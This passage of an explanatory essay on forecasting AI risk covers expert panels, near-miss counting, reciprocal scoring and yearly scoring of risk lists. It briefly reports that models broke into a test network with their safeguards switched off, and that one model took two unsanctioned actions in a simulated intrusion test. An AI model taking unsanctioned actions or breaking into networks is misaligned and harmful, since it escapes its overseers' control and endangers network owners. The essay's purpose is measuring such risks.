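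A new ability doesn't automatically produce incidents, though. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Results also depend on the target. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that broke into the institute's network, had failed against fully hardened targets in an earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The institute's result is a good reason to raise the estimated success rate of attacks on similar networks, but not to multiply every cyber incident count by five, because attackers' opportunities and the number of attempts may not have changed. Old counts also remain more useful for harms that don't depend on new abilities.

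### Separate questions and published uncertainty

Organisers can ask experts for the number of incidents and the average loss separately, then multiply the two to get expected harm. The MIT panel did part of this by having experts spread probabilities over five levels of harm. Overreliance ranked much higher among the panel's top concerns than it did for severity, so the ranking depends on the question. Separate questions make experts' answers easier to check, though this result doesn't show that they make experts more accurate.

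The main drawback is the time it takes experts. Saeri and colleagues kept their categories broad because finer ones would have multiplied the work, and even so about a fifth of the panel didn't finish all three rounds. A ballot with two questions about each of 12 risks would need only 24 answers from each expert.

Reporting uncertainty takes almost no extra work once the experts have answered. The MIT study's 95% intervals show how much its averages might change with a different panel of similar experts, but they don't cover mistakes that all such experts share.

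Ranges for future counts are more useful because people can check them against later events. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked skilled forecasters in August 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. The median forecast was 280,000 and the toll was just under 379,000, close to the forecasters' 75th percentile. A hospital that planned for the median would have been badly short of beds, and planning for the upper part of the range would have reduced the shortage.

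### Near misses and precursors

A precursor is an event that would lead to a disaster if the remaining safeguards also failed. Precursors are more common than disasters, so researchers can count them and estimate:

disasters a year = precursors a year × chance that the remaining safeguards fail

In the NRC example, the plant loses outside power about 0.049 times a year. Its backup equipment had failed to start once in 75 attempts, and combining that record with industry data gave a failure rate of 0.0074 per attempt. If the two failures are independent and there is no other backup, the plant would lose both supplies about once in 2,800 years. Engineers could estimate this with under ten years of the plant's own records. The estimate would understate the risk if one cause, such as an earthquake, could cut the power and damage the backup together.

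AI developers have begun to publish accounts of near misses. OpenAI, for example, has described a test in which one of its models took two unsanctioned actions while trying to get into a simulated network. These accounts usually leave out how many runs went as planned, so researchers can't tell whether a near miss happens once in ten runs or once in a million.

Companies would therefore have to log ordinary runs as well as failures, agree on what counts as a near miss, and share reports that might embarrass them. A company that looked harder for near misses would also report more of them than a careless competitor. For deliberate attacks, the chance that the remaining safeguards fail can rise once attackers have studied them, so last year's estimate may be too low.

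### Forecasts of checkable steps

Experts can also forecast steps on the way to a disaster. A good question in the summer of 2026 would have been "Will any AI model break into this test network by December?", because the answer came within months and affects the risk of cyberattacks. The institute's surprise shows that specialists can get such questions wrong. When they do, they should revise any risk estimate that depended on the wrong forecast.

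The evidence is weaker for using these forecasts to choose whom to trust on distant disasters. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of risk by 2100. Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in a forum discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, that identifying accurate AI forecasters is still a big challenge. Organisers also have to write precise questions and pay someone to determine the answers. They should choose steps that would change a decision, since an easily checked question may have little to do with the disaster.

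### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, organisers split forecasters with good records into two teams that don't communicate, then pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully has a reason to do the same. The 2022 tournament used this kind of reward for its questions about the distant future.

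The method can fail if forecasters expect each other to be lazy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many lives pandemics will take over the next century. They would win the prize if they all said zero, all said 100 million after a quick search, or all said 500 million after serious modelling. If they know that at least one of them always does the modelling, the other two have to do it too to win.

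In a randomised test, 1,284 people forecast ten outcomes, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. The researchers told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the real outcomes, a second that its forecasts would be compared with those of superforecasters, and a third that its prizes would be awarded by lottery. The table gives the median error on the main measure (lower is better), in standard deviations of the lottery group's scores.

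| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | -0.34 |
| Reciprocal scoring | -0.52 |
| Scoring against outcomes | -0.53 |
| 17 superforecasters, scored against outcomes | -0.87 |

In this test, reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring, though slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's full range of forecasts. Recruiting superforecasters made a bigger difference than either scoring rule. The test was cheap, with basic payments of about $7,400. But it used short-term questions with plenty of past data, so it can't show that the method works for events that have never happened.

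The researchers then had two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimate how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams' rankings correlated at 0.83, which shows that the method can produce a stable ranking but not that the ranking was accurate, especially as the forecasters were paid to match each other. Later studies supported the low ranks for contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. Several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy, though the studies defined such orders differently.

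In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. A forecaster with private information has a reason to leave it out if the other team won't have it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, the chance that all of them miss it is 60%. Unpublished results inside an AI company are probably closer to the second case, and may be the facts that matter most for AI risk.

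Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring because feedback on extreme risks is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. They say the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. For AI risks, the method is probably most useful for making forecasters work harder on questions that have no other check, but if both teams share a mistake, the scoring rewards them for keeping it.

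### Scoring past lists every year

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 check of its tournament showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress. EPSS improves partly because its developers keep testing it against new attacks. OWASP could also score each of its lists against the following year's incidents. It would have to label new records by the old definitions and allow for the defence effect. This would take staff time every year, but much less than running a new panel.

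Yearly scoring would also show how much weight the voters deserve. If voters forecast numbers of incidents, OWASP could compare those forecasts with well-recorded counts and calculate:

T = L / (average squared miss - L)

Subtracting L removes the misses that chance alone would cause. For risks expected to cause about 40 incidents a year, the experts' judgment is worth about three years of data if the average squared miss is 53, and about six weeks if it is 400. A single list of ten risks is too short to give a reliable figure, and one software flaw that causes dozens of related incidents would make the experts look less accurate than they are. After several years, OWASP could set a separate weight for each kind of risk. The experts' judgment might be worth years of data on prompt injection, which they work on every day, but only weeks of data on misinformation.
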